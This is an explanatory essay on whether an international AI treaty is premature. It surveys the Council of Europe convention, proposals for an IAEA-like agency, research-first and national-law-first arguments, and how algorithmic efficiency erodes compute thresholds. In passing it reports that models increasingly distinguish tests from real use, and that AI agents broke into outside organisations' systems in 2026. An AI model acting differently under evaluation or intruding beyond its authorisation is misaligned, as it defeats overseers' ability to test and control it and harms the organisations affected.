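# Is it too early for an international AI treaty? The argument and what should come first

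## What counts as a treaty on AI, and what exists so far

An international AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits the development or use of artificial intelligence, or sets conditions on it, usually with some means of checking that the parties comply. Calls for one multiplied in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT showed the public what large AI models could do. Critics replied that it was too early because scientists did not yet understand the technology well enough, and governments did not know their own interests or have the same ones. They argued that joint research, national laws, modest steps to build trust between rivals, or better tools for checking compliance had to come first. Supporters of a treaty answer that waiting is more dangerous. At the end of 2026 the disagreement continues, and the nearest thing to an AI treaty, a Council of Europe convention, has not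 entered into force.

### From shared expectations to inspected limits

Most of what governments have agreed about AI falls short of a treaty. The loosest form of agreement is a norm, a shared expectation about what states should and should not do, whether or not it appears in any law. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres (2023), the head of the United Nations, urged governments to accept the norm that people should always keep control of nuclear weapons.

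Soft law consists of principles, codes and declarations that states or companies endorse without taking on a legal duty. An example is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. All 193 member states adopted it in 2021, as Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick note in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023 but had still not adopted the recommendation when they wrote.

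A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice of tests, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they may build. An AI version would be a direct line that the United States and China could use to warn each other of an AI incident. The two governments have begun to talk about this subject.

A treaty creates duties in international law. It may have two parties or nearly two hundred. Some treaties set specific limits from the start, while others begin as framework conventions, such as the UN climate convention, which set aims and institutions and leave specific limits to later protocols. The strictest treaties add verification, which means methods for checking that other parties are complying. No AI treaty with strict verification exists, though researchers have drafted several. *International Agreements on AI Safety*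 (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the drafts and proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above the threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management, and a network of government AI safety institutes could halt development if it found the risks unacceptable.

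Treaties are not always stricter than other arrangements. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify whether states meet common AI standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A country outside that scheme could lose markets even without a treaty, whereas a treaty with vague duties and no inspectors may require very little of its members.

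### The atomic-energy model of 2023

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. They thought it conceivable that AI systems would surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for the most powerful projects. For any effort above a set level of capability or computing power, this agency could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable.

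The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watches for violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. That treaty dates from 1968, so even in the nuclear case the institution came before the limits it is now best known for policing. The OpenAI leaders also wanted to proceed in stages, with companies first adopting parts of the future rules voluntarily and individual countries then imposing them. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

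Guterres backed the idea within weeks. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying, "Only member states can create it," and names the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as another supporter. When the Security Council held its first debate on AI that July, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity. Besides the atomic agency, he named as models the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published science and does no inspections. Because these models differ so much, a government could support "a UN body for AI" in 2023 without agreeing to inspections.

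In the same speech, Guterres listed reasons why governing AI would be hard, many of which the critics would also give. Powerful models were already available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders and leave very little trace. Private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies, and governments had what he called a "huge skills gap".

By the end of 2023, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, had called the quest for international AI cooperation premature. In a March 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick judged that the search for a single institution had already faded because the problems were too varied, the actors too many and the geopolitics too difficult. They expected a "regime complex" instead, a patchwork of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. They argued that treaties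 would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, so progress would begin with nonbinding agreements and norms.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council says preparatory work began in 2019. The European Union and eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the drafting, but China did not.

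The convention requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It names principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. People must have a way to complain about AI systems that significantly affect their human rights, and enough information to contest a decision based substantially on one. Governments must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with testing before first use where appropriate. They must also consider whether to impose a moratorium or a ban on certain uses.

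Parties to the Council of Europe (2024) treaty mostly oversee their own compliance. Under its closing chapters, each party sets up or designates an independent national body to do this. Each party also reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, and the conference can make recommendations. There are no outside inspectors. A party may leave at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later.

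The convention's exclusions matter more for the dispute over whether a treaty is premature. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It sets no compute threshold and no limit on model capabilities. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore falls largely outside the convention while a company is still training it. For private companies, parties can either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly, and Ukraine that it will take other measures. The European Union will apply the principles through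 its AI Act.

By 23 October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Each signatory must also ratify the convention to accept its obligations. Only the European Union had done so by then, at a ministerial session in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The Union is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four had arrived on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before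 1 February 2027.

China cannot sign the convention, because only members of the organisation, states that helped to draft the text and the European Union may do so. Like any other state outside those groups, it can join only once the convention is in force, and only by an invitation that all the parties agree to.

For now, the specific rules that bind AI developers come from domestic and European law. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites the EU's AI Act, which imposes fines for violations, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which mainly aim to control information.

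The convention offers some support to both sides. Dozens of governments agreed on a binding text while the technology was still changing, and the preamble leaves room for further instruments on specific issues. But the convention does not cover military AI or most development before release, which are probably the subjects on which rival powers would find it hardest to agree. Two years after it opened for signature, it has one ratification. Because nobody asked the United States and China to limit frontier AI, the convention is weak evidence of whether they could agree to do so.

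### Three things "premature" can mean

The argument that it is too early for a treaty can rest on at least three different claims, and the remedy depends on which one the critic is making.

"Too early" may mean that nobody understands AI systems well enough to write sound limits for them. Scholefield and colleagues found that specialists generally regard evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, as an immature science. Changing the wording of a test can alter the result significantly, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty proposals in their review would begin to regulate models at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold spread, though some of that spread reflects how cautious the proposers are and what duties they attach to the threshold, rather than ignorance. Critics who have this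 in mind will want research first, perhaps like the joint scientific report that 28 nations commissioned at Britain's AI summit in November 2023. By their own standard, it will no longer be too early once independent teams can measure dangerous abilities reliably enough for a treaty to refer to the measurement.

The claim that it is too early may instead be about governments. A state may not have worked out what it wants from AI, or it may know and want something its rivals will not accept. Klein and Patrick describe American, European and Chinese approaches to the digital world as market-driven, rights-driven and state-driven, and they expect competition between major powers and between companies to work against global rules. If interests are unsettled, the natural first step is national law, because a government learns what rules it is willing to impose by imposing them at home. If interests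 are settled and opposed, confidence-building looks more useful. In both cases, the political test is whether the leading AI powers each see more to lose from an unrestrained race than from a limit that also binds them. Better laboratory science might influence that judgment but would not settle it.

The remaining claim is that governments could agree on the facts and want the same limit, yet lack the means to run an agreement. Software is easy to copy and move, as Guterres warned, and few officials have the skills to inspect it. Computing power is more promising to monitor. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that describes it as detectable and quantifiable because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. A critic who worries about means will want verification tools and trained staff before anyone signs. Inspectors would have to show that they can catch a forbidden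 training run in time, without exposing secrets the inspected side refuses to share.

Progress in one area need not bring progress in the others. For example, a serious accident could align the interests of rival governments within weeks without making their inspectors any better equipped.

On any of these readings, a critic who says "not yet" is committed to a condition that events could meet. Without one, the objection amounts to "never". The same person can say "not yet" to one agreement and "never" to another. Klein and Patrick expected that some commitments on AI might eventually become binding law while others would stay voluntary. OpenAI's leaders expected an inspection agency eventually, but doubted that anyone could stop the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

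Most people who call an AI treaty premature do not object to other forms of international cooperation. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, the researchers who think treaties are infeasible for now recommend voluntary standards and closer work among existing institutions. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, which predates the 2023 proposals, recommended aligned regulation, common technical standards and joint research projects, and stressed that cooperation did not require complete harmonisation. It also argued that the field's immaturity was a reason to start early, because governments could align their AI policies more closely before those policies developed into separate legal traditions.

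## The view that too little is known: research before rules

Critics who think governments do not yet understand AI well enough for a treaty want shared research to come first and rules to be based on its results. Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, made a detailed case for this order in 2024. Four policy researchers writing for the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that no central body could keep up with such fast-changing technology. The best evidence for both arguments concerns training compute, which many draft treaties use to decide which models to control. By the end of 2026, it had become a noticeably poorer guide to what a model can do.

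### Frazier's research-regulation cycle

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) mainly criticized domestic lawmakers. A US Senate working group had proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation, but its plans for studying the risks were much vaguer. He thought the EU's AI Act neglected risk research too. The argument also applies to treaties, which are usually harder to amend than national laws.

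Frazier argues that governments will regulate a technology once the public uses it and its dangers show, but nothing guarantees that anyone will study those dangers beforehand, since a company can rarely sell the results. Without such study, lawmakers react to whichever accidents occur. He proposes a "research-regulation cycle" in which researchers investigate the risks of a new technology and turn their findings into recommendations that officials can act on. Governments then make rules from those recommendations and use the rules to fund research on the questions that remain.

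His example is car safety in the United States. Insurers and local and state governments send accident reports to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the federal highway safety agency. Engineers there use the reports to design crash tests that expose weaknesses in cars, and they publish the test procedures and results. Regulators then update safety standards and crash-reporting rules, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. A core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists runs the Institute's tests, so a small body can have a large effect if regulators trust it.

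Frazier acknowledges that research did not come first in this history. Insurers began crash testing only after the dangers of cars had become obvious, and for decades regulators relied on accident reports that often lacked information about causes. The example is good evidence that research improves rules, but weaker evidence that governments should wait for research before making them. The cycle also depends on crash reports, some of which the law requires. An AI version might need a binding duty to report incidents before researchers had much to study.

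For AI, Frazier wants "risk research" that looks for unanticipated dangers, including dangers of no commercial interest. This research would need money, expertise and independence, and he doubts that any one country would supply all three. When he wrote, Meta alone planned to spend billions of dollars on chips, while the US National Science Foundation was overseeing $140 million for six AI research projects, only some of them about risk. A proposed national research resource would have cost $2.6 billion initially and served about 19,000 users. But its planners also wanted it to help maintain American dominance in AI, and California's plan for a public computing cluster had a similar commercial purpose. Frazier expects foreign experts to avoid institutions with such aims, and their researchers to have less freedom to focus on risk.

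He also warns that even a rich country may not sustain expensive research alone. In 1992 the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding a giant American particle collider, while CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was working on a similar machine at about an eighth of the cost.

### Why a panel and not a laboratory

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would bring researchers, chips and data to one place. Frazier thinks the conditions that made CERN work are missing. A small group of European states founded it after the Second World War, when enthusiasm for international institutions was high. Its convention limits it to pure science and rules out military work. Members agreed to increase their contributions automatically, with no promise that the money would return to their own economies. Several of them closed national physics laboratories and moved the staff and funds to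 CERN.

Governments treat AI as a source of military and economic power, so they would hesitate to give up chips or leading researchers in this way. The United States has restricted chip exports to China and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to limit theirs. Even allies hold back from each other. US law, for example, bars Japanese nationals from sensitive government-sponsored research. Members would also have to agree on what the laboratory was for. It could test models that companies submit, or it could develop ways to make models safer. Frazier expects that each addition to its mission might make some governments less willing to take part.

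The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) requires much less of its members. Teams of scientists assess published research rather than run experiments, outside experts and governments comment on drafts, and the 195 member governments work by consensus. For one part of the panel's Fifth Assessment Report, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second. Governments that want milder conclusions can challenge the findings before publication, which Frazier thinks makes the final report more credible. An AI panel could assess scattered research in the same way without requiring anyone to give up a data centre.

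Frazier does not want an exact copy of the IPCC, which takes six or seven years over each assessment, far too slow for AI. The panel also relies on volunteers, and AI experts have many well-paid alternatives. Its budget is small and insecure. When the Trump administration withdrew support in 2017, the panel lost about $2 million, nearly half of its annual operating costs.

The climate precedent also shows that a first agreement may need little research. About a hundred authors wrote the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, and fewer than twenty of them represented the Global South. The report still helped bring about the UN climate convention, which governments adopted two years later. Frazier doesn't say how much researchers must know before regulation begins. A modest framework convention after a first round of research would fit his cycle, so he is closer to some supporters of a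 treaty than his title suggests.

### A network of forums

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) called efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature and ill-suited". The criticism was aimed at proposals by Guterres and OpenAI's leaders for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and his colleagues were not advising governments to wait, and three of the four had worked on the earlier Brookings report that urged an early start.

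The four researchers first argue that too little is known about what the models can do. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after building it, as they did when language models turned out to write computer code well. Other companies can then train a released model further, which may change its abilities again. The researchers doubt that any single body could keep track of these abilities without constant help from industry and outside experts.

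Like Klein and Patrick, they expect competition between major powers to hold back global agreement. They add that many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its extreme risks. States may therefore agree on one subject years before another, and different states may join each agreement. The researchers think broad consensus on military AI must begin with the United States and China.

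They propose a "network of networks", modelled on the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. If one forum stalls, governments can make progress in another, and everyone can learn from overlapping efforts by treating them as experiments. Their main example is the G7 group of rich democracies, which took up AI in 2016 and passed the subject to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The OECD adopted ethical principles in 2019. After ChatGPT appeared, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers by the end of 2023, and the OECD then built a system for companies to report how they apply it.

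That was fast for diplomacy, but every step produced soft law. The enforceable rules in the Brookings survey are domestic or European laws. A network can adapt quickly partly because its members have to accept so few obligations.

The argument is also directed at a single central institution, which a treaty need not create. States could agree to report serious AI incidents, for example, and leave technical standards to the bodies that already write them. Kerry and colleagues do not say when consolidation would stop being premature. They expect networked governance to remain the only form of cooperation that can respond to AI's pace, which amounts to rejecting a central body permanently. Their comparison with the internet also shows a risk, because engineers had to add security and privacy protections after people were already using it. Adding protections later would fail if the first serious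 harm from AI were irreversible.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objected more bluntly in June 2026, comparing restrictions on AI with banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so legislators in 1920 could not have known which designs would be dangerous or how useful the engines would become. The comparison is more persuasive against a ban on superintelligence, which does not exist yet, than against rules for testing models that millions of people already use. Governments did not need to foresee the jet engine to sign a convention in Paris in 1919 that required airworthiness certificates for aircraft on international flights.

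Companies with a stake in the outcome help fund some of this work. Meta and the Knight Foundation funded the series that included Frazier's paper, but they did not choose his topic or edit the text. Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings. This funding does not make the arguments wrong, and the main technical claim behind them can be checked by calculation.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

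A treaty that limits dangerous models must define which models it covers. Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities cannot be tested until the model exists. However, developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this trend. They combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

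C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb over a year, a developer can reach the same capability with the old compute divided by exp(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell about sixfold each year.

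Suppose governments want to control a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today. If better methods cut that requirement sixfold each year, the capability will take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. A treaty with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would soon miss any developer who used those methods.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The separate Llama families give central estimates of four, five and twenty, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the joint survey that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit, put the gain in training efficiency at about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI supports an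 international halt to the development of superintelligence. The table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
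| Ho and colleagues, central | 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| MIRI, low | 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| MIRI, high | 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The higher rates may be more relevant to a treaty, because a single efficient developer is enough to get round a threshold. MIRI looked at the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold. However, they assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that researchers still lack a clear account of what drives the gains and whether they persist across scales.

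Events in 2026 bore out the general concern. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some of these models set new performance records. A threshold of 10^26 had seemed reasonable in 2025, when Anthropic supported a California law that used it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that reliance on this threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

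This is one company's disclosure, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The word "most" also means that its largest models may have used more. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a worrying model took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods then improved threefold, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. Nesov's figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound, because a threshold keeps working as long as it stays below the compute needed for the capability that governments fear.

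Compute has become a poorer measure for another reason. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes how developers now get large gains from later stages, and from data that other models generate. Rules on compute often don't count this work.

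A fixed threshold also catches more and more models, because companies keep building bigger ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's disclosure, however, is a reason to lower it. A treaty body would have both problems, and no single number would solve them.

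### Whether thresholds and research can be adjusted

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, such as evaluations and risk assessments. It recommends that regulators update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes. The treaty then need not set exactly the right number, because crossing the threshold leads to a test, and the result determines what happens next.

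Governments can also set a low threshold from the start. At a sixfold yearly gain, each tenfold reduction makes the threshold last about 15 months longer. For a capability that requires 10^26 today, a threshold of 10^24 would last about two and a half years, or little more than one year at the highest MIRI rate. Some draft agreements set much lower thresholds for this reason. However, inspectors would have to examine many ordinary models, and the parties would need a way to change the figure without ratifying a new treaty each time.

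The efficiency gains come from research, so a treaty could restrict that research as well, but this would be harder than limiting large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute went into developing individual methods. Developing FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in language models, took about 6.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly one sixteen-thousandth of the EU's threshold. A cap on training compute would not have prevented it, so governments would have to control what researchers study or publish. Such controls could also restrict work that Frazier wants more of, because studying how models learn may help make them both safer and cheaper to train.

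The threshold calculation therefore rules out a treaty that sets one number permanently. It is a weaker objection to an agreement with regular revisions and direct tests of capability, provided that the tests work.

### What shared research has produced

Frazier's proposal is no longer hypothetical. Governments have set up several bodies that resemble his panel, although none matches it fully.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest to the IPCC model. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the group of international experts who write it. The first full edition, in January 2025, found that developers "still understand little" about how their general-purpose models operate. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed. The second edition, in February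 2026, reported that testing models before release had become harder because more of them could distinguish a test from real use.

This schedule is a clear improvement on the IPCC's. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall more than 46,000-fold over a six-year assessment cycle. But the experts summarise evidence and do not recommend policies. The one binding international text on AI, the Council of Europe convention, opened for signature before their first full edition appeared, so it cannot be credited to their work.

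The UN has created a second panel. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states agreed to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a series of "global dialogues" where governments and others can discuss how to govern it. According to Kerry and colleagues, the panel's purpose is to build scientific understanding by assessing impact, risk and opportunity. The General Assembly formally established the Independent International Scientific Panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. Neither the panel nor the dialogues can adopt rules. The American objection is a problem for Frazier's plan, which depends on governments accepting a panel's findings because they helped to oversee it. The panel's reports matter most in the United States, which has the leading AI companies, but they will carry less weight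 there if the government disputes the panel itself.

The work of national safety institutes is closer to crash testing. Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada and France had established or announced institutes by early 2025. These countries formed a network with Singapore and the EU's AI Office in November 2024. Members work on methods for testing models and assessing risks, and on ways to recognise one another's results. China joined the 2023 declaration that launched this effort but did not sign its successor in Seoul. It has its own network of universities and research institutes instead. The EU is the only member whose testing feeds directly into a binding law, the AI Act, which came out of the EU's own legislative process.

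None of these bodies has led to a binding international rule. Supporters of doing research first could fairly reply that all of these bodies are young. They were also designed to inform governments, and a government that does not want a treaty can read their reports and still decline to negotiate.

### Whether the facts are now settled enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used to accept much of the case for waiting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic foresaw possible dangers from biological weapons and uncontrolled AI systems, but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed laws might have imposed useless work while missing the main risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, and he thinks requirements of little value can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort.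 The company therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. This information would help governments write better rules later.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that time had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose computer security abilities had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and essential infrastructure. He proposed a system like the one for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

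This fits Frazier's cycle well, since transparency produced evidence that now supports specific rules. Amodei keeps some of the old caution. He thinks stricter controls may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material, but warns against getting "ahead of ourselves". He wants a coalition of democracies rather than a treaty with every major power. Its members would coordinate their safety standards, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. Amodei answers the claim that nobody knows enough to regulate, but leaves open whether rival governments know enough to bind one another.

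Several facts that such an agreement might need are still in dispute, including how to measure progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies slow development so that safety work can keep up, by agreeing on limits tied partly to pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Figures from his article, reported by Radar Digital, show why. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. Loss at OpenAI has also fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in earlier years, without a similar jump in measured capability, and researchers do not agree on why.

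Testing capabilities directly is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied abilities that could speed up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they concluded that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. A treaty that replaced compute thresholds with capability tests would face this problem.

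The most important dispute is over how much AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that no system can yet design and build its successor without people, and that such a system is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. If it did, the efficiency gains in the table above could speed up and governments would have less time to revise a treaty.

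METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the confidential evidence METR examined inside the company had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers.

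More time will not settle a question like this if outside scientists cannot see or publish the data. Frazier's crash testers could buy a car and drive it into a wall, but researchers who study frontier AI need permission from the companies that build it. The research that is supposed to precede binding rules may therefore first require a binding right of access.

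## The view that governments are not ready: national law first, or a treaty after a crisis

Several writers think a treaty is premature mainly because governments do not yet know what they want from AI or agree with their rivals about it. Better research could show what an AI model can do, but it would not solve this political problem. Some of these writers want countries to regulate AI at home first. Others expect governments to accept binding limits only after AI has caused a serious crisis, and would use the time until then to prepare. The crisis argument had an early test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents built by American companies broke into outside organisations' systems.

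### Starting at home

Marietje Schaake's *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation*, published in Foreign Affairs in December 2023, opens with that autumn's diplomacy. The G7 had released a nonbinding code of conduct for developers, 28 countries had pledged at a summit in Britain to cooperate on AI risks, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to start talks on military AI. In early December, EU lawmakers also reached a political agreement on the AI Act, which Schaake expected to reduce the technology's risks and set a global standard. Of these initiatives, only the AI Act would create duties that a regulator could enforce.

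Schaake explained a few weeks later why governments need not wait for new international rules. GZERO Media's *AI regulation means adapting old laws for new tech* quotes her saying that nobody needed AI to understand that discrimination is illegal, or that governments must protect national security. Many of the problems AI causes are familiar, so national authorities can begin with the laws, courts and penalties they already have. This works well for a biased hiring tool but less well for a model that helps someone abroad build a weapon, because the victims' government may have no authority over the developer.

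She still supported a role for the United Nations. In the same month, she and three other members of the executive committee of the UN's advisory body on AI published *What Global AI Governance Must Do* (Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues). *What Global AI Governance Must Do* argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to organise a global response, and foresaw international monitoring of dangerous incidents and possibly "even enforcement action". In October 2024 Bremmer and Schaake (2024) welcomed the UN's Global Digital Compact, which had taken up several of the advisory body's recommendations, including the scientific panel. They pointed out that 118 countries had not belonged to any AI governance framework.

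Schaake's positions are compatible if the UN and national governments do different jobs. The October article says that governance must happen "at the nation-state level as well", and that the UN's first task is to get countries to agree on the scale of the opportunity and the challenges, "not to compel governance". On this reading, it was too early in 2023 for binding global rules, but not too early to build a shared body of evidence.

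Her views on governments' interests are harder to reconcile. The October article calls AI a rare global issue on which every country can gain, unlike climate change. But in an interview that March, Schaake (2024) described "cut-throat competition" between the United States and China. She also saw a divide between countries that could focus on regulation and investment and developing countries that worried more about access. If the March description is right, governments given the same facts by a scientific panel would still want different rules.

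The 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the United States put most of its effort into domestic rules that other countries could later copy, though it does not object to diplomacy. It predicts only "narrow windows of opportunity" for international agreement, and says a country with a working system would be best placed to use them. A government could also affect foreign companies without a treaty. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* describes proposals to regulate AI within key countries and rely on those laws to change conditions elsewhere.

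National law may not teach governments much about limiting frontier AI, though. The physicist Steven Koonin, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes the use of AI within a country from the development of ever more capable models. Koonin (2026) considers regulation of domestic use broadly feasible and says it is already under way, but he sees structural obstacles to controlling development, including the difficulty of checking what others are doing. A government could therefore become good at regulating AI in hospitals and banks without learning how to make a limit on AI training effective in other countries. According to Scholefield and colleagues, many researchers prefer international agreements to domestic regulation alone because the supply chain for AI hardware and the harms from AI both cross borders.

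The United States has also been slow to pass a national AI law. According to Brookings, Illinois enacted the first American requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models, building on laws in California and New York. Brookings was still urging Congress in 2026 to pass a federal law with licences for frontier models. If a treaty had to wait for settled American law, Congress would in effect decide when everyone else could begin.

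*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) avoids this problem by treating domestic regulation as one of four institutions that governments could build gradually, alongside an international AI agency, an agreement on chips and an American-led partnership with allies. Its nuclear comparison also counts against a strict order, because domestic rules and the international agency developed together. Countries have been adding to their domestic rules on nuclear power for some seventy years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957.

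Konstantinos Komaitis wants governments to develop expertise before they create a global institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), he warns that governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. He supports mandatory testing before release, but would build the capacity for it from the bottom up, through separate organisations that share standards. His concern applies to national law as much as to treaties, because a parliament that cannot test a model independently will struggle to write good rules for it.

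### Leicht's case against a treaty made in advance

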